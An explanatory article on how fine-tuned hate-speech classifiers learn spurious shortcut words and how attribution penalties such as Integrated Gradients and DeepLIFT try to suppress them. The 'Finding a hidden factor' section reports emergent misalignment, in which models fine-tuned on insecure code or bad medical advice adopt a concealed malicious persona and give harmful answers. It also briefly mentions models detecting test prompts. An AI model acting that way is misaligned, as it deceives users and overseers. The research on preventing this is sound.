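# Penalising spurious words with feature-attribution scores when fine-tuning language models

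## Word shortcuts in fine-tuned text classifiers

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a few labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Developers often build one by taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled examples. Such classifiers can do well on text that resembles those examples but make foolish-looking mistakes on other text. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, report a hate-speech classifier that labelled both "Genocide is never ok" and "Women are goddesses" as hateful. They trace the errors to the words "genocide" and "women", which the model had learned to associate with hate.

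The wrong labels alone don't prove that diagnosis. A direct test would be to replace "women" with another word and see whether the label changes. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) show a similar error in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, where a model flagged both a racist post from the social network Gab and a non-hateful New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa. Both texts contain the word "black".

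### How a classifier comes to lean on a word

Both groups used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer word is split into several, which is why word lists in this literature contain fragments such as "##ists", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. BERT then represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding.

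BERT puts a special marker token in front of the text and passes all the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's numbers using information from the other tokens, so "black" ends up with different numbers in a news report and in an insult. A simple final layer turns the marker's final numbers into one score per label, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. The model can therefore use context, but whether it does depends on training.

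That training has two stages. In pretraining, BERT learns to predict hidden words in unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it is trained further on labelled examples of one task; Bose and colleagues made six passes over their training posts. The classification loss for each post is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

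This loss does not depend on how the model arrives at a label. If "football" occurs almost only in posts labelled hateful, a model can lower its loss by relying on that word, which is probably easier than learning what makes a remark about women contemptuous. The link between the word and the label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in the data the model will be used on. A shortcut word is a word whose spurious correlation with a label the model has learned to use.

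Ordinary testing tends to miss a classifier's reliance on shortcut words. Researchers usually test on part of the dataset that they held out from training, and a shortcut word works as well in this in-domain test as it did in training. An out-of-domain test uses data from a different distribution. The model trains on a source corpus, and the test posts come from a target corpus that other people collected in another way. In the target corpus, the shortcut word may not help predict the label, or may lead the model to the wrong one.

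These tests usually report macro-F1 because accuracy can hide a classifier's failure to detect the rarer class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier flags 80 posts, 40 of them correctly. For the hateful class, precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) is 0.50 and recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags) is 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.44. For the harmless class, F1 is 0.95. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 0.69, or 69 on the 0–100 scale that most papers use. This classifier and one that never flags anything both have an accuracy of 90%, but the second has an F1 of zero on hateful posts and a macro-F1 of only 47.

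### What keyword sampling does to a corpus

Hate-speech corpora are unusually prone to shortcut words because of how researchers collect them. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At 1%, a team would have to label 100,000 random tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. Most teams therefore collect text from where they expect abuse, often by searching for keywords.

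Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, searched Twitter for 17 terms, including "feminazi", "islam terrorism" and "MKR", short for the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The search returned 136,052 tweets over two months. Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither. As they expected, the search returned some harmless uses of charged words, but the tweets also covered a narrow set of topics.

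Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in this corpus by how strongly they were associated with the abusive label. "Commentator" came first and "football" third, with "announcer" and "sport" also in the top ten, because many of the tweets attacked women who worked as football commentators. None of these words was among the 17 search terms, so reading the search list would not have revealed them. In a corpus closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten were insults, slurs and swear words.

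Wiegand and colleagues trained a FastText classifier on the Waseem corpus and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but the researchers judged at most 5% to be abusive. FastText is much simpler than BERT and uses little context, so BERT might flag fewer. Still, in *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) found that "football", "sports" and "commentary" were among the corpus-specific words that most influenced the labels given by a BERT model trained on the same corpus.

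To test how much an abusive-language classifier relied on topic words, Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 that had no apparent relation to abuse from both the training and test data. In-domain macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Some of the remaining performance may depend on other shortcut words, since they examined only the 100 words most strongly associated with the abusive label and expected there to be more. A model could also do well by learning three people's habits of speech, because two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones.

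On five other corpora, the classifier trained on Waseem scored between 53.0 and 61.7. Wiegand and colleagues attribute this to sampling, and the football test supports them for this corpus. The evidence that sampling explains why some corpora are harder than others is weaker, because their corpora also differ in platform and type of text. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated these factors by drawing topic-based and random samples from the same source. F1 on abusive posts was lower for topic-based samples than for random ones, falling from 65.6 to 52.0 on Wikipedia discussion pages and from 33.7 to 28.9 on news comments. The gap between the two sources was far larger than either fall, so a poor score on a new corpus can have causes unrelated to shortcut words.

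### Three corpora

Much of the later evidence comes from the Waseem corpus and two others.

HatEval is the English part of a dataset that Basile, Bosco and colleagues built for a public competition and described in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019). It has 13,000 tweets, half about immigrants and half about women. The organisers followed the accounts of likely victims, downloaded the histories of known haters and filtered Twitter by keywords such as "migrant", "refugee" and "#buildthatwall". Only about 10% of the tweets they labelled were hateful, so they over-represented hateful tweets, which make up 42% of the data.

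The third corpus, which later papers call Dynamic or Vidgen, consists of entries written for the dataset rather than collected posts. For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds to try to fool a classifier, and 54% of the entries are hateful. The first-round classifier had trained on nearly 470,000 entries from 11 existing datasets, and 54.7% of what the annotators wrote fooled it. In later rounds, half of the entries were small edits that reversed another entry's label, such as turning an attack on gay people into a remark about how wonderful it is to have them around. The same identity terms (words that name a social group) therefore appear under both labels, so a single word is a less useful clue.

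Even with this design, the data contained some regularities. At one point, annotators wrote many sentences from a fixed template, changing only the group's name. The model learned these easily, and Vidgen and colleagues banned the practice. Scores also dropped substantially when they tested on writing by annotators who were not represented in the training data.

The table lists the corpora, in the versions Bose and colleagues used in their work on dynamically refined regularization, and gives the macro-F1 of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The test is in-domain when the source and target are the same corpus.

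| Source corpus | Posts | Hateful | Tested on HatEval | Tested on Waseem | Tested on Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 12,993 | 42.1% | 43.3 | 67.5 | 53.2 |
| Waseem | 10,900 | 26.8% | 52.6 | 85.4 | 46.7 |
| Dynamic | 40,623 | 54.4% | 63.3 | 60.3 | 85.1 |

Models trained on Waseem or Dynamic lose between 22 and 39 points when tested on a different corpus. A model trained on HatEval, however, does worse on HatEval's own test set than on either of the other corpora, and a model trained on Dynamic beats it on that test set by 20 points. Bose and colleagues attribute this to a difficult test set. Another reason may be that most of the training tweets against women came from earlier competitions, so the test set may not be fully in-domain. The out-of-domain scores are also slightly too high, because Bose and colleagues used a small labelled sample of the target corpus to select their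 models.

The Waseem corpus has shrunk since 2016 because Waseem and Hovy released tweet identifiers rather than texts, and some of the tweets are no longer available. By the time Bose and colleagues downloaded it, most of the racist tweets were gone, and words about race occurred mainly in harmless posts. This created a shortcut in the opposite direction, with words about race becoming a sign that a post was harmless. A model trained on this version classified a comment as harmless even though its writer claimed not to hate Asian people but said they definitely didn't like them.

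### The remedy and what it assumes

Adding data can repair a corpus in which words such as "football" and "commentator" are spuriously linked to a label. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly sampled tweets that contain these words, since most such tweets will be harmless, until the words no longer predict the label. This requires new labelling for every suspicious word.

Another approach leaves the data unchanged and adds an attribution penalty to the classification loss. A method such as Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT gives each word an attribution score, which measures how much the word contributed to one prediction. The developer chooses the words that ought not to matter, and the penalty grows as their scores move away from a target, usually zero. A factor called the penalty strength sets how much weight training gives to keeping those scores near the target relative to predicting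 the labels correctly. The words stay in the text, so the model can still process the sentence around them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), by Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez, gave an early statement of the idea, with the goal of correct predictions that rest on the right evidence.

The case for expecting this to help on new data runs through four premises.

1. A person or a procedure can name the misleading words.
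2. The attribution score measures the model's reliance on a word, meaning how much the output changes when the word changes. Scores that do this well are faithful.
3. Pushing the score down in training pushes reliance down too, and does so in texts the model has never processed.
4. The model then relies on something that holds in the new data.

Penalising a spurious word can fail in several ways. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT on the Waseem corpus and penalises "football". If the attribution score is unfaithful, the penalty lowers the score but the model still flags football tweets. Even if the score is faithful, the penalty applies only to training posts, so the model might ignore "football" in those and still rely on it in other kinds of sentence. And even if the model stops relying on "football" everywhere, "commentator", "announcer" and "sport" appear in the same tweets and are linked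 to the label nearly as strongly, so the model can rely on them instead, with no improvement. Penalising those words too helps only if the list is close to complete, and Wiegand and colleagues, who had the corpus to work from, did not think theirs was.

A better score on a target corpus does not establish the premises either. An extra term in the loss can change how a model trains in ways that have little to do with the penalised words, so macro-F1 can improve even when any one of the four steps fails.

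## When a word's link to a label is spurious

A developer who wants to penalise misleading words has to decide which ones they are. "Football" in the Waseem corpus looks like an easy choice, since nothing about football makes a tweet abusive. "Women" is harder because it also misleads classifiers, but whether a post is hateful can depend on it. Researchers have called both kinds of link spurious, but they define the term differently, so which words a developer would penalise depends on the definition.

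### Competing definitions

Under one definition, a link is spurious if it holds in some datasets but not in others, so a model should learn only the relationships that hold in all of them. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) applies this principle to text, where encyclopedias, news, social media and film subtitles can serve as the different datasets. The definition suits developers, who care about performance on new data. But it requires several datasets, and these may share a fault. If researchers build every hate-speech corpus by searching for abuse, "women" may correlate with the hateful label in all of them. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that someone also has to decide how badly a link must generalise before it counts as spurious.

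Another definition, based on causes, treats a word's link to a label as spurious if changing the word would not change the correct label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of "Spielberg", which is associated with positive reviews because many of Spielberg's films were well received. They searched film reviews for similar passages that differed in one word. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and "it works under the direction of kevin" both came from positive sentences, which suggests that the name makes no difference. By contrast, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive and "it's rare to see a movie that" was negative. Two people who sorted words into spurious and genuine agreed on 96% of them, so the judgement is often easy.

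Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalised this idea in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the director, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. Such a model gives the same output whichever director the review is about.

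Veitch and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the invariant model that does best on the training data also does best among invariant models on new data. The main conditions are that the causal relationships and the label proportions stay the same, and that only the non-causal link changes. The proof compares invariant models only with one another, so a model that uses the director's name could still do better on a particular target corpus. The analyst must still choose Z, because using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable in one application and not in another.

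Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single word should predict the label in a task that requires understanding language. Even "amazing" should not count on its own as evidence of a positive review, because people also use it sarcastically or with a negation. If there are two labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one word. Gardner and colleagues call a task with this property a competency problem.

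Real datasets depart from this ideal because people's choices favour some combinations of words and labels. Suppose a data collector discards a share r of the negative texts that contain "amazing". The probability of a positive label given "amazing" is then 1/(2 − r), so discarding half of these texts raises it from 0.5 to 0.67. Collecting more data in the same way does not lower this probability.

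Gardner and colleagues looked for such departures in SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels. For each word they computed

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, here one third. Because they tested 28,000 words, z has to reach about 5 before a link counts as real. A word that occurs 100 times, half of them with one label, has a z of only 3.5. A word that occurs 10,000 times has a z of 5.7 even if the share is just 36%. The test therefore picks out many common words with slight leanings, including "for", "to", "there" and "near".

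These leanings do affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI, it assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability if the word was among those most strongly linked to that label than if it was among those least linked to it. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences. Still, it's hard to see what a developer would gain by penalising "for" and "to". The definition may be a good standard for testing language understanding, but it is far too broad for choosing which words to penalise.

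Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar that produces reviews such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious" to show that a word can predict a label without affecting it, or affect it without predicting it. Suppose that 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. A review that mentions pizza is then positive 80% of the time, although changing the dish never changes the sentiment. Now suppose that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. "Delicious" and "isn't" are then each as common in negative reviews (such as "isn't delicious") as in positive ones. Neither word alone predicts the label, but changing either would reverse it. So counting words and labels can suggest which links might be harmful, but deciding which ones are takes knowledge of the task, which is Eisenstein's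 main conclusion.

Schwartz and Stanovsky raise a different problem for Gardner's definition. Removing every link between a single word and a label doesn't remove every shortcut. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often under both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then longer combinations, but a dataset balanced for every combination contains nothing to learn. They also think a word's usual meaning is worth knowing, since a reader often has too little context and needs something to fall back on.

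### Ignoring a word or reading it in context

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer the distinction that matters most for a penalty. They describe the relation between a word x and a label y with two probabilities:

- **Necessity:** given a text that contains x and has label y, the probability that the correct label would change if another word that fits replaced x.
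- **Sufficiency:** given a text that lacks x and has a different label, the probability that the correct label would become y if x were there.

Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. This makes nearly every word somewhat spurious, as they admit. But some of these words are irrelevant because they also have low necessity, while others are necessary but don't determine the label alone. Pushing a word's attribution score to zero makes sense if the word is irrelevant, but the model has to learn how necessary words combine with the rest of the text.

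Replacing a director's name, such as "Spielberg", almost never changes whether a film review is positive, so the model should ignore such names. There are exceptions, such as a review that places a film on a similar level to *Titanic*, where the judgement depends on the title. These are probably rare enough that ignoring names does little harm. "Football" and "commentator" seem to have similarly little bearing on the labels in the Waseem corpus.

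**"Not" in an inference task** is different because it can affect the correct label without determining it. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the first sentence is about a differential that "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the second is "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, but many other negated sentences agree with the sentence before them.

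The definitions conflict over negation. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) note that negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions. The link is therefore unstable, even though "not" helps determine the correct label. Joshi and colleagues attribute part of the link to crowdworkers, who tend to negate the first sentence when they need to write a contradiction. A model should unlearn the correlation this habit creates while still using "not" to understand the sentence.

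Classifiers can also underuse negation. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech classifiers, mostly written from templates with a slot for a group's name. Two fine-tuned BERT models correctly classified only 12.8% and 12.0% of harmless negated sentences, such as ones saying that no member of a group deserves to die. Penalising "no" would probably make the models even less accurate on these sentences.

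To test what happens when a model loses a necessary feature, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and then repeatedly removed information about one feature from its internal representation of the text. Removing information about an irrelevant "!!" they had planted had little effect on accuracy, but removing information about how many words the two input sentences shared, which is often necessary, caused a large drop on the examples they measured. This is only indirect evidence about attribution penalties, because they work differently and the necessary feature was not a single word. But a penalty that succeeded in making a model ignore "not" should cause a similar drop, because the model could no longer tell a sentence from its negation.

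**An identity term in an insult** is necessary too. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) contrasts "I hate women", which is hateful, with "I hate pizza", which isn't. The labels differ because hate speech, as Röttger and colleagues define it, is abuse that targets a protected group, or people for belonging to one. If replacing "women" with "pizza" didn't change a model's output, the model would mislabel one of the sentences.

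Yet classifiers clearly rely too much on these terms. The two BERT models recognised 88.6% and 90.7% of explicit expressions of hatred towards a group, but correctly classified only 21.7% and 52.9% of positive statements such as "I love immigrants" as non-hateful. They need to give more weight to "love" and "hate", and to use the group's name to work out whom the sentence is about. They should ignore *which* protected group it names, since "I hate women" and "I hate immigrants" are both hateful. A target attribution of zero does not capture this, because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the word with an uninformative baseline input, not with another group's name. A mild penalty might still help, because the classification loss continues to reward the model for recognising "I hate women" as hateful, so training could reduce the model's reliance on "women" without eliminating it.

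A swear word in a friendly sentence should often have no effect on the model's prediction, but this depends on the label. If the label is "contains profanity", the swear word is enough to decide it. If the label is hate speech, adding the f-word to a demand that some group shut up, or to a friend's complaint about a long day, doesn't change the label, because the demand is already hateful and the complaint is still harmless. But when someone writes the f-word directly before a group's name, the swear word is what makes the phrase hostile. The model therefore has to read the word in context, even if it can ignore it in most sentences.

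Some classifiers avoid this problem. Röttger and colleagues' BERT models passed 99% and 100% of harmless sentences with profanity. AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming platform Twitch, did worse when Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*. They asked a language model to write harmless sentences, including educational and empowering ones, around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. Of the harmless entries it blocked from the Dynamic corpus, nearly 73% contained profanity. This is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how common profanity was among the harmless entries that AutoMod let through.

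Sometimes the relevant context is outside the text. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowdworkers relabelled 8,018 tweets, this time with the preceding conversation visible. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%, and labels on tweets with profanity often changed from abusive to harmless. A classifier that receives one tweet at a time cannot make that correction, even if it is fine-tuned with a penalty on spurious words.

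### Shortcuts that no single word carries

An attribution penalty must target particular features of the input. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) identify them with a mask that gives every input feature in each training example a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully irrelevant. When the mask is right, the gains can be very large. Ghitu and colleagues planted an artificial cue in film reviews, and after ordinary training the model's accuracy was 0.1% on the group of reviews where it did worst. A penalty on the gradients of the masked features raised this to 64.7%, and their more robust version raised it to 83.0%, although results varied a lot between runs. However, they knew exactly where the cue was because they had put it there themselves.

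The word-overlap shortcut isn't tied to any particular word. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor", though all three sentences have the same content words. A model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words gets the second pair wrong. Joshi and colleagues tested BERT on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut. BERT was right on 99.2% of the pairs with entailment and 12.9% of those without. On high-overlap pairs from the dataset it had trained on, it got 82.5% of the non-entailment cases right, so unfamiliar grammar probably explains part of its failure on HANS.

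There is no sensible word to penalise here. "Doctor" contributes to the shortcut only because it occurs in both sentences, and the model needs it to work out who paid whom. Overlap is also necessary in Joshi and colleagues' sense, because if "teacher" replaces "actor" in the second sentence, the first no longer implies it.

Text length raises a similar problem because it is a property of the whole text, and penalising every word would also suppress the content. Veitch and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, so length, enthusiasm and helpfulness go together. Writing style, such as that of the few accounts behind most of the abuse in the Waseem corpus, is also spread over the whole text, in spelling, punctuation and ordinary words. A word list might include a few favourite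 expressions but would miss most of the style.

### Finding a hidden factor in the weights

A persona or a political slant is harder still to locate in the input. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for such factors in the weights of a fine-tuned model. Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated topics. Fine-tuning on code with concealed security flaws can have this effect. They suggest that the model learns both to write such code and to adopt the persona of someone hiding malicious intent, because every example involves both. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, fine-tuning on the same kind of code with an educational framing did not cause the wider misalignment, which supports this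 explanation.

Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small update ΔW for each of many weight matrices.
2. Find the strongest pattern in each update with a singular value decomposition. The pattern has the form uvᵀ, where v is a direction in the layer's input and u is a direction in its output.
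3. Discard the updates and fine-tune again from the original model. At every step, replace the gradient g with g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ, which removes the part of g that lies along the pattern.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue for removing the correlation, not the factor. Other methods erase a persona's direction from the model's internal activations, which also removes the direction's legitimate uses in the pretrained model. GRASP leaves the original weights unchanged and only stops fine-tuning from adding to the pattern. The same reasoning applies to "women" in a hate-speech classifier, which should keep the word's meaning without learning that it signals hate.

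The method assumes that the strongest pattern is the spurious one. Specifically, it assumes that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, that the task spreads its effect over many directions, and that the persona's push is much stronger than the task's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, there is a lower bound on how well the pattern matches the true persona, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is 1 − 2t/(s√r), minus an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Here s is the average strength of the persona's push, t is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the task is narrow or its push is strong, the guarantee disappears. The researchers advise developers to inspect the pattern and use their knowledge of the domain to judge whether to remove it.

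GRASP was tested on three tasks, the first with a 32-billion-parameter model and the other two with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
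| Right-leaning financial posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The strongest result is on insecure code, where GRASP kept nearly all of the task score. This score is the share of code completions with a vulnerability, which the model was trained to produce. An existing method that erased labelled directions during training left 0.5% of answers misaligned and had a task score of only 84.8%.

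In the medical test, the task score measures how closely answers follow the subtly wrong style of the training data. Erasing the pattern from the activations while the model was answering reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the task score fell to 1.18, which fits the argument against removing the factor itself. Erasing it during training, however, gave a task score of 2.85, higher than GRASP's, though 1.3% of answers were misaligned, more than with GRASP.

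The political test is less convincing. The probability of a right-leaning answer on non-financial topics was 0.336 before fine-tuning, so GRASP prevented a little over half of the drift. The original model's financial answers scored 1.69 for substance. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that score, and GRASP avoided only about a quarter of the loss.

None of these tasks was text classification, where GRASP's assumptions may well fail. A two-label classifier has a much narrower task than a model that writes code or gives advice. The strongest pattern in its update could be the distinction between hateful and harmless text, and blocking that pattern would stop the classifier from learning the task.

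## How attribution methods score a word

A penalty on "football" acts on the word's attribution score, φ, but attribution methods can give the same word in the same text very different scores. If the score is zero, the penalty has nothing to reduce, even if the model would flag almost any other text containing the word.

Every method treats the classifier as a function F that takes the tokens' embeddings and returns one number. This number may be the probability of the hateful label or its logit, the label's score before conversion into a probability. Kennedy and colleagues use the "hate" logit minus the "non-hate" logit, so a word with a positive score pushed their classifier towards "hate".

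### A classifier with a hidden shortcut

Let a classifier be F = min(1, s + c), where an output of 1 means "hateful" and 0 means "not hateful". The variable s is 1 if the text contains a shortcut word, such as "football", and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the text contains a truly hateful word and 0 otherwise. The classifier correctly flags every text with the hateful word, but it also flags every text with "football".

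When a training post contains both words, the sum s + c is 2, but the output can't rise above 1, so either word alone would have produced the same output. Researchers call this saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same function to show how simple attribution methods fail. Saturation is probably common in hate-speech corpora, because a hateful tweet about football commentators usually contains an insult as well as the topic word.

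### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient of F with respect to a token's embedding measures how fast the output changes when the embedding changes slightly. One forward pass through the model, which computes the output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, cover every token in the text. An embedding in the standard version of BERT has 768 numbers, so its gradient does too, and researchers often use the length of that vector as the score:

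φᵢ = ‖∂F/∂xᵢ‖,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. A length can't be negative, so this score doesn't show which label a word favours. In the example, the output stays at 1 when s or c changes slightly, so both words score 0.

Input times gradient multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

In a linear model, input times gradient is a feature's value times its coefficient. But the product is zero whenever the gradient is zero, so both words score 0 again. The score can also jump when the output barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs 0 until its input x reaches 10, and x − 10 after that. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01, but input times gradient gives x a score of 10.01.

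Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces a word with padding, the meaningless filler that makes texts equally long, and measures how much the output falls:

φᵢ = F(x) − F(x with word i replaced by padding).

This takes one extra forward pass for each word scored. In the example, removing either word leaves the output at 1, so both score 0.

That zero is correct for this post, but a model's reliance on a word can differ from text to text. In a post with "football" and no hateful word, removing "football" would change the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion would give it a score of 1 and a penalty could act on that score. However, the training corpus has few such posts. Most of them are harmless, so the classification loss already penalises the wrong label.

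Scoring the logit instead of the probability can help, but not if the saturation happens in an earlier layer. Suppose the logit is s + c, and the cap at 1 represents its conversion to a probability. All three methods then give each word a score of 1, even when both words are present. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, scored the probability of the toxic label, whereas Kennedy and colleagues scored logits.

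### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around the flat region by measuring gradients all the way from an uninformative baseline input x′ to the actual input x. For number d in the embedding of token i, the score is

φᵢ,d = (xᵢ,d − x′ᵢ,d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,d dα.

In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average:

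1. Choose a baseline, such as embeddings that consist entirely of zeros.
2. Create m blends of the baseline and the text, moving α in equal steps from 0 to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at each blend and average the gradients.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between the text and the baseline.
5. Add up the results over all the numbers in a token's embedding to get one score for the token.

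With a baseline of s = c = 0, both words have the value α along the path, and the output is min(1, 2α). The gradient for each word is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so each word scores 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output for the post and the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

Σφᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

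It guarantees that some word gets a nonzero score whenever the output differs from the baseline output, but it doesn't determine each word's share of the total. If the path raised s to 1 before raising c, the shortcut word would get 1 and the hateful word 0. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path is the only one that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

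Removing "football" has an effect of 0 in posts where the hateful word is present and 1 in posts where it isn't, so the score of 0.5 matches neither. The score shows that the model uses the word, but its size depends partly on the convention for dividing credit.

This convention can give odd results when a model needs two words together. Suppose a model computes F = min(a, b), where a = 1 is the strength of an identity term and b = 3 is that of a hostile word. As both values increase proportionally from zero, the output always equals a, so Integrated Gradients gives the identity term a score of 1 and the hostile word 0. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the words could be added, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these methods somewhat subjective. But a penalty on the identity term would be much stronger with Integrated Gradients,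 even though this model correctly uses the term only in combination with hostility.

Still, the method can find real shortcut words. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts what type of answer a question needs, they found that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

The number of steps, m, determines the accuracy and the compute needed, since each step takes a forward and a backward pass. With five steps, the gradients in the example are 1 at α = 0.2 and α = 0.4, and 0 at the other three points. Each word then scores 0.4, so the total is 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is too far off.

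Liu and Avci used 50 steps in their penalty and also tried 10 to save training time. Fifty steps is still common when no training is involved. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used 50 steps and a zero baseline to find which words led Microsoft's Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also compares the text with a baseline, which they call a reference. It needs only one backward pass because it uses the total change in each unit of the network rather than gradients at many points.

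The model first processes the reference, then the text. For every unit, DeepLIFT records the difference between the two activations, written Δ. It then divides the change in the output, Δt, among the inputs so that their contributions add up to Δt. To pass these contributions back through the layers, it uses multipliers. A multiplier is the contribution of an input divided by the change in that input:

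m = C/Δx,

where C is the contribution. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. For a function of one input, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. Multipliers combine across layers by the same chain rule as gradients: multiply along each route from input to output, then add up the routes.

A network can compute min(1, s + c) in three stages:

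| Stage | Reference (neither word) | Post (both words) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 − s − c | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = max(0, u) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| F = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from s to u is −1, the one from u to h is −1/−2 = 0.5, and the one from h to F is −1. Their product is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in s, which is 1, gives the shortcut word a score of 0.5. The same calculation gives the hateful word 0.5.

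Although the scores match those of Integrated Gradients here, DeepLIFT's can depend on how a network performs a calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always produce the same output:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. So training against a DeepLIFT score could, in principle, change the score without changing the model's predictions.

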